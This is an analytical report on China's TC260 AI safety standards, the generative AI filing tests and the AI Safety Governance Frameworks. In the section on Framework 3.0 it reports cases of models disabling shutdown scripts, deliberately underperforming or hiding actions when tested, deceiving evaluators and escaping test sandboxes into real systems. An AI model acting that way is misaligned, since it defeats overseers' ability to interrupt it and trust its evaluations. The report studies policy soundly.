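# Chinese technical standards as a route for AI safety: TC260 and its governance frameworks

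## TC260 and how a Chinese technical standard gains force

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, or TC260, is the national standards committee that writes most of China's standards on the safety and security of artificial intelligence. Observers of Chinese AI policy disagree about whether its work turns ideas about AI safety into rules that developers follow, or whether most of those ideas are never put into practice. The answer depends first on how a technical standard gains force in China, because nearly everything TC260 publishes on AI is formally voluntary.

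TC260 belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, the national standards body, which represents the country in the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese institutions that resemble the American and British AI safety institutes, reports that one of the committee's working groups then covered AI together with quantum computing, blockchain and cloud computing. AI safety has had its own working group, WG9, since March 2026.

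A second authority, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), guides TC260's AI work. The CAC is the country's internet regulator and main online censorship office, and *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) called it the clear leader among the agencies that govern AI. The CAC endorsed TC260's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and proposed the standard on labelling AI-generated content that TC260 later drafted.

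Companies, universities and state institutes write the standards. Forty-one organisations drafted the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the standard for generative AI services numbered GB/T 45654-2025. They include Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan universities, the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax also took part, so developers help write the tests later applied to their own products.

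The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which makes many of these texts ambiguous in English. The Chinese drafters translated the title of the generative AI standard as "basic security requirements". Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, preferred "safety". Their translation of a 2024 draft, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, explains that the text is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, and less about deliberate abuse or sabotage. The finished standard covers both safety and security, with rules against discriminatory answers and a requirement that developers separate the computing environment used for training from the one that runs the service. A Chinese "AI safety standard" may therefore deal with hacking, censorship, product quality or dangerous capabilities, and readers can tell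 which only from its contents.

### Kinds of document and how TC260 drafts them

China's Standardization Law divides national standards into mandatory and recommended ones. The current version took effect in January 2018, according to NPC Observer. Firms must implement mandatory standards, which carry the prefix GB. Under the law, the state only "encourages adoption" of recommended standards, which are marked GB/T, according to a translation by the consultancy AppInChina.

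TC260 also publishes two kinds of document that rank below national standards and are quicker to produce. Technical documents set out requirements that may later become national standards, and practice guides give advice on implementation. In early 2025, SESEC, a project that keeps a European standards expert in China, counted twelve recommended standards, one technical document and three practice guides that TC260 had published on AI. TC260 had not yet published a mandatory standard on AI but was developing one.

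A national standard begins as a project proposal. Under the law translated in SESEC's *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017), the central standardization department checks each proposal for a mandatory standard against the legal conditions and approves the project. Provincial standardization departments may also submit proposals. TC260 proposed GB/T 45654-2025. Under committee rules translated by SESEC (2019), a leading organisation then takes responsibility for the draft, and other participants join it. TC260 posts a draft for public comment, and the drafters revise it. The Standardization Administration and its parent, the State Administration for Market Regulation, issue the final text.

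Technical documents skip that last stage because TC260 releases them in its own name. Outside accounts sometimes misattribute them. For example, *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) attributes the technical document TC260-003 to the Standardization Administration, but the document's title page lists only TC260 as the issuer.

### Routes to binding force

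The law gives force directly to a mandatory standard. This route is the best documented, and for AI it is the least used.

A regulation can also refer to a standard, so that anyone who ignores the standard breaks the regulation. China's main rules for chatbots and image generators, the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), come close to this. They require certain providers to carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions", but name no TC260 document. The explicit link is in the standard, TC260-003, whose general provisions begin by stating that it supports the Interim Measures.

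How a regulator uses a standard when deciding on applications matters more in practice. TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), directs providers applying to the CAC to assess themselves by its methods and submit the resulting report. It is also meant as a reference for authorities judging how safe a service is. When it was published, SESEC described it as a clear standard for the assessment that the Interim Measures require. How CAC officials weigh the results in their review has to be inferred, because the CAC does not explain its decisions in any detail.

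Customers can also add pressure to comply. TC260-003 requires a provider that builds on another company's foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt) to use one already registered with the authorities, so a company that wants to sell its model to Chinese app developers has a commercial reason to register it. It is much less clear how often buyers write TC260 standards into contracts, and claims about market demand for conformity are mostly inferred from such incentives.

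### From the 2023 measures to GB/T 45654-2025

Generative AI regulation is the fullest example of a broad legal duty becoming a numerical test. The CAC and six other central bodies issued the Interim Measures in July 2023, effective 15 August. The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a company or university that develops a model without offering it to the public.

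Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values", keep out content that the law prohibits, prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property, fair competition and the rights of other people, and make their services more transparent, accurate and reliable. Article 13 also requires them to provide "safe, stable, and sustained services". None of these clauses specifies how many bad answers a service may give.

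TC260 supplied the numbers. It published a draft for comment in October 2023 and the finished TC260-003 at the end of February 2024, about seven months after the Interim Measures appeared. An appendix turns the five heads of Article 4 into 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate core socialist values, among them incitement to subvert state power, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, and "false and harmful information";
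- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age, occupation or health;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, including harm to physical or mental health, defamation, and breach of privacy;
- two failures that matter in sensitive uses such as medicine, counselling and finance: grossly inaccurate content, and content that is not wrong but is of no help to the user.

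In May 2024 TC260 released a draft national standard based on the technical document. The final version, GB/T 45654-2025, followed on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025. This was a little over two years after the first draft of the technical document, and for most of that time providers could already use the technical document.

The national standard keeps the 31 risks and the main thresholds. It adds rules for models that run on a user's own device, a duty to inspect models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), and a checking procedure for each requirement. It drops the clause on registered foundation models, the requirement that providers assess their chip supply chain, and a brief warning about severe risks. TC260-003 called for measures such as suspension against a user who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times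 in a day. The national standard lets the provider set the number.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes GB/T 45654-2025 as setting concrete criteria for the goals of the Interim Measures. The standard remains recommended rather than mandatory.

### The tests and their thresholds

To test its model, a provider must first build its own library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, which it updates weekly, and three banks of test questions. The largest is for checking whether the model's answers contain any of the 31 risks, and it needs at least 50 questions for each risk in the political and discrimination groups and at least 20 for each of the others. The other two banks contain questions the model must refuse to answer and questions it must not refuse, respectively.

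| What the provider tests | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by hand, 1,000 by software | At least 90% clean |
| Model refuses what it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Model answers what it should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data contain none of the 31 risks | Not applicable | 4,000 items by hand, 10% of the data by software | At least 96% clean by hand, 98% by software |

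Before any of this, the provider samples each source of training data, such as a website or an open dataset. It may not collect from a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", an official category that includes lawful but undesirable material.

On the main test, a model passes with as many as 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000. On the refusal tests, it must decline at least 285 of 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of 300 permitted ones. The limit on declining permitted questions is meant to make it hard for a developer to pass by having the model refuse everything sensitive instead of answering acceptably. The bank of permitted questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", with at least 20 questions on each topic.

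These thresholds are less exact than they look because the provider writes the questions, and mild questions yield higher scores than clever ones. The national standard limits this by defining test questions as ones that can draw risky output from the model, but it sets no measure of difficulty. As a result, 90% scores from two companies are hard to compare.

### Filing: how a voluntary test decides a launch

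The tests gain practical force through filing, the registration with the CAC that a public generative AI service needs before launch. Sheehan traces filing to a 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which created an online registry and required developers to submit a security self-assessment. Regulators reused it for synthetic media in 2022 and for generative AI in 2023. Article 17 of the Interim Measures applies the requirement to services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase officials have read broadly enough to cover most public chatbots.

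Article 17 of the Interim Measures makes the assessment and the filing compulsory. TC260-003 specifies the assessment and the report that goes to the CAC, and GB/T 45654-2025 states in its introduction that it supports filing, testing and evaluation. The CAC reviews the material. A provider that launches without filing breaches the Measures, and under Article 21 the authorities can order it to correct the breach and, if it refuses or the case is serious, to suspend the service. No law directly requires a company to adopt GB/T 45654-2025, but a company that ignores it has no evident way to show the regulator that its service is safe. An account in Lawfare makes the stronger claim that applicants must pass benchmarks on the 31 risks.

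TC260-003 is more flexible than that summary implies. The provider, or an outside assessor it hires, marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable. For a requirement that is not met, the provider can show that a different measure achieves the same effect or set out a plan for meeting it later. The overall verdict can then be that the service partly meets the requirements. If the provider does the assessment itself, three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, must sign the report. GB/T 45654-2025 has no clause allowing such explanations and rates most items simply as compliant or non-compliant. Neither document requires a model that scores 88% to stay off the market. The CAC makes that decision, and how it handles near misses is not public.

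Nick Corvino's March 2026 ChinaTalk article, *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, examines the trade in compliance services and gives some idea of how the review works in practice. He reports more than 6,000 filings to date, counting both products and algorithms, including 67 from Alibaba, ten from Huawei and three from DeepSeek. A safety assessment report runs to over 100 pages. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Corvino says that test sets contain 20,000 to 70,000 questions, far more than the minimum of 3,000 required for the three question banks.

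Corvino also approached vendors on the shopping site Taobao, posing as a student start-up that had adapted one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about US$2,000 to US$11,000) for a full generative AI filing. One vendor promised to write the documents in 15 working days, predicted about four months of review, and offered a full refund if the CAC rejected the application. The refund offer suggests that rejection is a real possibility, though sales talk is weak evidence about a regulator's standards. Reviews typically take two to five months, and a failed application can delay a launch by up to a year, a delay that hurts a small firm far more than the fee does.

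Many Chinese cities and districts also make filing a condition for rewards, research grants or subsidised computing power, though filing seldom guarantees them. Three companies that sell testing or compliance services, Baidu, NetEase and the safety company RealAI, helped to draft GB/T 45654-2025.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that even leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority in its own right. The content of the official test therefore strongly influences what safety work these companies do. However, CSET's introduction to the Standardization Administration of China text cautions that fierce competition and the rapid release of new models make it unclear how far anyone can enforce the text's stricter demands.

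### The mandatory standard on labelling

The labelling standard, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory by law and took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies within its scope must follow it even if they have nothing to file, and they don't have to infer from a regulator's practice that it binds them.

The national labelling standard began as lower-level guidance. Article 12 of the Interim Measures already required providers to label generated images and video under the 2022 rules on synthetic media. In 2023 TC260 issued a practice guide on how to do so, which Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* classes as a supporting document for the Interim Measures. The CAC then proposed a national standard on the same subject, and TC260 took on the drafting. Chinese labelling standards now cover text, images, audio and video. According to Wong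 and Fedasiuk, they require both visible marks and metadata inside the file.

Labelling thus went from advice to legal obligation in about two years, while the content tests became only a recommended standard. The subject matter probably explains part of the difference. An inspector can open a file and see whether it has a label, but deciding whether an answer harms "the national image" takes judgement, and the keyword lists and question banks used to judge this change every week or month. A recommended standard that the CAC applies through filing leaves officials more discretion than a fixed legal requirement would. GB/T 45654-2025 also includes a check that labels comply with national rules, so a provider that neglects labelling risks problems with its filing as well as a breach of the mandatory standard.

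## The argument that standards turn safety ideas into practice

The generative AI tests and the labelling standard grew out of duties that regulators had already imposed. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, argue more broadly that the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework is an early sign of which safety ideas TC260 will write into technical standards. These include ideas about severe risks: help with biological, chemical, nuclear or large cyber attacks, and loss of human control over AI. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, shares much of this view.

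The argument has four premises:

1. Concern about AI risks among Chinese scientists, engineers and policy advisers enters the Framework, because such people help to write it.
2. The Framework guides TC260's choice of which standards to draft.
3. Those standards change what developers do.
4. China moves from guidance to requirements faster than the United States has done with the AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023.

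Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, make all four claims with varying confidence. They call the Framework an "actionable roadmap" for Chinese officials, but say only that it "could" preview coming standards and that China is "likely" to move faster than the United States.

Concordia AI's statements relate mainly to the first two premises. After the first Framework came out, Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng said in a talk, *AI Policy in China*, that the Framework's extensive treatment of frontier risks (those of the most advanced models) could indicate how Chinese standards bodies were thinking. Ng added that it was not yet clear how final standards would incorporate these concerns.

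### Expert concern and the three Frameworks

In August 2024, Sheehan described a shift in Chinese opinion in his article *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*. TC260 published Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024 and has replaced it every September since.

The argument for the first premise is based on who writes these documents. TC260 released version 2.0 with the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, under the CAC's guidance. That version's acknowledgements name the most influential technical organisations close to the government, as well as leading laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre among the drafters of version 3.0.

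Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an analysis of version 2.0, observes that Chinese academics debate AI governance intensely but that much of this debate seems to have little influence on policy. Writing the Framework gives experts a more direct way to influence policy than publishing articles does. However, version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, so it can include every contributor's concern without anyone having to rank them. Sheehan and Singer treat the ranking as an open question but expect control of political content to remain the top priority. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, published in May 2026, cited version 2.0 as a sign that Beijing was considering AI safety but had not settled its position.

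All three versions deal with severe risks. Version 1.0 already had a passage on AI becoming uncontrollable in the future, which Ng quoted. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, announced that version as "including frontier risks". Version 2.0 covered loss of control in more depth and proposed countermeasures.

Version 2.0 warns that terrorists could acquire knowledge of "nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons" through AI systems that retrieve documents to answer questions. Sheehan and Singer think this may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training data includes knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The framework recommends keeping sensitive material in these fields out of the training data. To address loss of control, it calls for humans to retain the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers and one-click control"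 for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a Beijing Institute of Technology professor who wrote one of the expert explainers of version 2.0, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of its most important updates.

Version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. A flaw in such a model can spread to every product that other companies build on it, and criminals can more easily train "malicious models". In response, the document only calls for better assessment of how flaws spread, a countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

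TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, adds risks that come from models' own behaviour. Its preface says that AI already shows signs of "recursive self-improvement" and that people need to watch whether its development will outrun human foresight and control. The section on model safety warns that a model pursuing a goal may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and may "actively deceive evaluators, hide its real capabilities and refuse user instructions".

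The drafters give three examples, which they take from industry reports:

- models that kept working after a user told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script;
- models that recognised a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done;
- models that broke out of an isolated test environment to raise their scores and intruded into real outside systems.

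They conclude that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a model and to trust a safety evaluation. This affects TC260's own methods too, because testing generative AI services with question banks relies on a model answering in a test as it would in use.

Version 3.0 also treats AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, as a separate category of risk. It covers stolen or excessive permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. The drafters warn that an agent with a legitimate task may form an intention to attack a computer system and carry out the attack without human direction. An appendix on managing agent risks takes up nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, attributes the new emphasis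 to the tangible effects that agents' actions in virtual space now have in the real world.

According to a column in Jewish World Review, Concordia's 2026 annual report describes a similar shift in official concern, from what AI systems can say to what they can do. The column also reports that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. The Framework and the research literature have moved in the same direction, as the first premise predicts, though both may simply be responding to the same advances in AI. Version 3.0 still lists promoting AI innovation as the first priority.

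### From Framework to draft standard

In January 2025, four months after Framework 1.0, TC260 released a draft plan, the AI Safety Standards System, that maps the existing and future standards TC260 considers necessary to carry out the Framework. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) described the plan as an example of frontier risks entering technical standards plans. The plan is the most direct evidence for the second premise because in it TC260 ties its drafting programme to the Framework.

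Sheehan and Singer cite the standards on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect within nine months, as an example of the plan in practice. Labelling is a weak test of the premise because work on it began before the first Framework, as did the drafting of the generative AI standard, GB/T 45654-2025. TC260 would probably have finished both without the Framework.

Risk grading is a better test of this argument, because Sheehan and Singer identify it as a key addition in version 2.0 of the framework, and formal work on a standard came afterwards.

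| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 proposes grading AI risks by level of intelligence, nature of application and scale of application |
| Ten days later | TC260 invites organisations to help draft a standard on categorising and grading risks |
| 4 April 2026 | TC260 lists the classification and grading of AI applications among its priorities for the year |
| 15 July 2026 | TC260 releases a draft national standard for public comment |
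| 14 September 2026 | Framework 3.0 includes an appendix on the principles of risk grading |

The idea went from a proposal in a non-binding document to the full draft of a national standard in ten months. China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) describes how the draft works. A developer or operator first classifies an application by its setting of use, its task (such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously), and its capability and autonomy. They then judge how probable and how severe each risk is, and assign one of five levels: low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major. The strictest applicable level determines the grade of the whole application. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics.

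The draft standard adapts the Framework's grading factors. The scale of an application is one of the three factors in version 2.0, and version 3.0 keeps it, but the draft standard's three dimensions of classification replace it with the application's task. Scale may still count when a company judges how severe a risk would be.

China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027 and calls the consultation unusually long. The year is probably an error, because a 60-day comment period starting on 15 July would end on 13 September 2026. The date affects the argument about speed. If comments close in 2026, TC260 could finish the standard within about two years of Framework 2.0, but if they close in 2027, the draft would only just be out of consultation by then.

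A grade's effect on safety depends on the duties that regulators attach to each level. Version 2.0 leaves these duties to the regulators of individual sectors and urges them to adopt and adapt the grading system. Some of this work has begun. In July 2026 TC260 called for participants to draft documents on the security of AI applications in finance, healthcare and broadcasting.

### WG9 and its programme for 2026

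TC260 announced WG9, its working group on AI safety, on 20 March 2026. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs it. According to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, the four vice-chairs are:

- Zhang Zhen of CNCERT;
- Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank and testing body under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology;
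- Sheng Xiaobao of the Ministry of Public Security's Third Research Institute;
- Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. Four days later TC260 published six priorities for the year: the classification and grading of AI applications, the maturity of organisations' AI security capabilities, human-like interactive services, agents, guardrails, and the protection of data and personal information. Concordia expects the group to speed up the drafting of national standards.

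More than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations attended the group's second plenary meeting in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, where they discussed 16 proposed national standards, as Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports. The group held a third meeting on 18 July at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Sina's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026) afterwards reported that AI safety standards in six fields would soon go out for public comment.

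Some of this programme comes from outside the Framework. The priority on human-like services matches a binding regulation on AI companions, which the CAC and four other agencies published in draft in December 2025 and issued in final form on 10 April 2026. The standards for these services support a regulation, as the generative AI tests do.

Work on agents became more urgent in February and March 2026, when several government agencies warned about OpenClaw, an AI agent that had spread quickly in China, and TC260 released a draft practice guide on installing, configuring and removing it safely. TC260 then published a 90-page report on agents, which AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) summarises. The report sets out 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. Concordia thinks a basic security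 framework for agents is likely to come first. The report deals mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways to intervene in a running system.

All of this came before Framework 3.0 and its appendix on agents, so on this subject the Framework followed standards work already under way. The Framework can still help outsiders predict standards, because the same committee produces both. But the second premise overstates the Framework's role if it means that each idea starts there and then moves into a standard.

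An updated Standards System would make the link easier to check by showing which of the risks added since 2024 TC260 intends to cover. TC260 had not published one by April 2026, when Concordia suggested that a revision might be among WG9's first tasks. WG9's mandate includes proposing a structured system of AI safety standards. According to Sina, the group was still working on the system's architecture in July, which suggests that the revision remained unfinished ten months after Framework 2.0.

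### Effects on developers and the comparison with NIST

The filing process is the best support for the third premise, because a formally voluntary test affects whether a chatbot can launch. Standards derived from the Framework are less certain to gain similar force. Wen describes version 3.0 as a benchmark that regulators "may follow" when they oversee AI products, and adds that companies can win users' trust by adopting its recommendations. The pressure that a standard on grading or agents puts on developers will therefore depend on whether regulators use it and how strictly they apply it.

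Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre says in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CNR, that China urgently needs regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. By then, GB/T 45654-2025 had for ten months required developers to inspect their models for backdoors, so a requirement in a standard evidently does not create the capacity to check it. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies tells CNR that the intended system combines self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties and spot checks by regulators.

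Sheehan and Singer call China's AI safety standards immature and write that the country's evaluation of frontier risks lags behind that of the United States. They say standards appeal to the Communist Party because experts can revise them often and because they may make burdensome new regulations unnecessary.

This complicates the fourth premise. Sheehan and Singer compare Framework 2.0 with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework because both offer guidance without legal force, and they predict that China will turn its version into "binding technical standards and regulatory tools much faster". The prediction is plausible because a single Chinese regulator guides the Framework, oversees the committee's work on AI standards and decides on filings. Drafting since then has been fast, with the call for participants taking ten days and a public draft on risk grading taking ten months. But the record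 does not yet include a binding rule on severe risks that started in the Framework. The only mandatory AI standard clearly linked to the Standards System covers labelling, and its origins are older.

Geopolitechs reads the same arrangement differently. In its account, the CAC did not hurry to issue new binding law after its rules on generative AI, and the yearly Framework let it keep its influence through TC260. On this reading, the Framework could partly replace regulation instead of preparing for it. The 2026 regulation on AI companions shows that the CAC is still willing to make binding rules, though on a subject far from weapons or loss of control.

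### Domestic and foreign audiences

If TC260 writes the Framework mainly for foreigners, its passages on severe risks may be diplomacy and a poor guide to future standards. Sheehan and Singer take this possibility seriously. Version 2.0 states that TC260 wrote version 1.0 to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative and to promote consensus among governments. TC260 published official English translations of both versions, and both propose some international cooperation, such as sharing information about AI threats.

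Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that the main audience is domestic. TC260 released version 2.0 during the CAC's annual Cybersecurity Week, an event for the Chinese public. The United Nations General Assembly met the following week, but China used those meetings to present a different proposal, on international cooperation in applying AI. Sheehan and Singer also give weight to the Framework's record of leading to Chinese standards, but this evidence depends on the second premise and cannot independently support it. The entry *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies the first version as applying primarily to the private sector.

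Version 3.0 adds evidence of both a domestic and a foreign audience. TC260 again launched it at Cybersecurity Week, this time in Jinan, and the experts who explained it on state media talked mostly about Chinese companies, testing and regulators. But Xinhua again placed the series under the Global AI Governance Initiative, and the document prints the Chinese and English texts together. It also calls for cooperation through the World AI Cooperation Organization and criticizes certain countries for using export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software, which only makes sense if it is also meant for foreign governments. Concordia titled the September brief on the document in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump".

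The two purposes are compatible and may apply to different parts of the text. A government can list severe risks to show other countries that it takes them seriously while its standards committee works on grading and agents for use at home. The call for drafters ten days after version 2.0 is strong evidence that TC260 intended the grading system for domestic use, but it is little evidence of how the committee intends to use the passages on weapons and self-improving AI.

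## Doubts about severe risks, content control and rival bodies

Sheehan and Singer's argument faces three main objections. Severe risks appear in the Framework but rarely in the standards. The rules that developers must follow mostly serve political control of content. TC260 is also only one of several Chinese bodies that write AI safety rules or run tests.

### Severe risks in the standards themselves

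TC260-003, a technical document used in filing and the basis for the generative AI standard, did name severe risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that the document mentioned deception, self-replication and the ability to create malware or biological and chemical weapons. It had no test for them because its question banks cover only the 31 listed risks. TC260 dropped the passage from the draft national standard in May 2024 and did not restore it in the final text, GB/T 45654-2025.

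The order of events casts some doubt on the view that the Framework guides the standards. Framework 1.0, with its passage on AI becoming uncontrollable, came out in September 2024, while the national standard was still a draft. The drafters had seven more months to restore the passage missing from the standard, but did not.

Two companion standards came out with GB/T 45654-2025. One covers how developers filter training data for the same 31 risks. The other covers annotation, the labelling and rating of examples that developers use to fine-tune a model. It requires at least 200 examples for each risk, though the drafters cut the share of annotations that must concern safety from 30% to 3%. Chinese standards can therefore set numerical requirements for training as well as finished services. Concordia found that all three standards deal with risks in models already in use rather than emerging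 risks.

On 22 September 2025, a week after Framework 2.0, TC260 issued a practice guide on responding to AI emergencies. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, it covers harmful content, data security breaches and attacks on AI systems. Companies classify incidents into four levels based on the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Large-scale misinformation that threatens national security falls into the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data into the one below. The guide calls for response teams, drills, real-time monitoring and reports to regulators. Its closest reference to a severe risk is an AI system sharing hacking techniques, which it lists as an example of harmful content. Concordia found no mention of other dangerous misuse or of loss of control.

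TC260's 2026 report on agents goes a little further. It sorts 11 threats by whether they affect how an agent perceives, plans, remembers or acts. AI Safety in China sees some concern about loss of control in the report's proposals for limiting autonomy and interrupting a running system. The report also proposes eight standards, including one on testing agents' security and others on connections between agents and on agents that work in groups. TC260 has not yet drafted these standards, so nobody is required to run the security test.

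| Document | Names a severe risk? | Requires a test for it? | Sets a threshold for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260-003 (2024) | Yes: deception, self-replication, malware, biological and chemical weapons | No | No |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | No | No | No |
| Companion standards on training data and annotation (2025) | No | No | No |
| Emergency response guide (2025) | Briefly: help with cyberattacks | No | No |
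| Report on agents (2026) | Indirectly: limits on autonomy | No, but proposes a testing standard | No |

Most of this evidence comes from Concordia, which joined WG9 in 2026 and wants Chinese policy to take severe risks seriously. This makes its finding that the standards leave out such risks more credible.

One reply is that drafters begin with common harms that they know how to measure. A report that CAICT published in November 2025 supports this explanation. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT proposed ranking risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because the harm, though very severe, is unlikely in the near term. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. A CAICT official is a vice-chair of WG9, so this ranking may be a better guide to the next few standards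 than the Framework's unranked list.

Another reply is that political attention has grown since TC260 wrote most of these documents. Xi Jinping spoke of AI "loss of control" at the World AI Conference in July 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically in connection with AI. Arcesati adds that it is unclear whether Chinese leaders are worried about alignment, making a model's goals match what people intend. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects the speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release. But Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group points out that China still places only modest requirements on foundation models.

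In Framework 3.0, published two months after the speech, TC260 made preventing loss of control part of one of its five governing principles. A standard requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities would put that principle into practice, but WG9's six priorities for 2026 do not include such a test. The grading standard and the work on agents could still include one.

### Political control of content

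Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, argued in 2025 that Western observers were wrong to think Chinese and foreign ideas of AI safety were converging. He criticised Sheehan for arguing that the Chinese term had begun to include international concerns about existential risk. Singer had cited a safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 as evidence of "strong similarity" between Chinese and foreign developers. Colville replied that ten of those companies had contributed to the generative AI standards, so the standards probably showed what the signatories meant by safety.

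The standard's list of risks starts with violations of "core socialist values". Colville also examined sample test questions that were marketed as a supplement to the standard and partly written by one of its key drafting bodies. The questions treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible terrorism.

Colville then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 named none and described the government's support for ethnic cultures instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some, but also recommended government-sponsored initiatives. The test was small, but the DeepSeek answer came through OpenRouter, an outside hosting service, which suggests that the model's training shaped the answer, not just a filter on DeepSeek's own app.

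The test is less political than Colville's account implies. Political content accounts for eight of the 31 risks and at least 400 of the 2,000 questions in the main bank, slightly less than discrimination on both counts. Colville acknowledges that some of the risks match international concerns. But discrimination and consumer protection are also current harms, so including them doesn't strengthen the claim about severe risks.

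Alvin Wang Graylin, a contributor to Asia Society's account of the 2026 World AI Conference, spoke to people close to the regulators, who said that in practice "safety" meant security and control of information. Graylin found little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse and thought proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain support. According to CAICT's 2025 report, foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported in September that the minister of state security had listed threats to the political regime among AI's six principal risks.

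Sheehan and Singer accept part of this criticism because they expect control of political content to remain the top priority. They differ from Colville on whether severe risks can also become a priority. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference as Graylin, thinks they can. He writes that *anquan* has more often referred to public safety and social stability, but that the 2026 conference suggested this was beginning to change. He cites the example of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director chairs WG9. The laboratory treats safety as an engineering problem to test for throughout a model's development.

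Triolo's examples come mainly from research institutes, while Graylin was describing regulators and commercial laboratories. Both accounts may be accurate, but Graylin's is more relevant to which rules are binding, because the CAC, a regulator, decides on filings.

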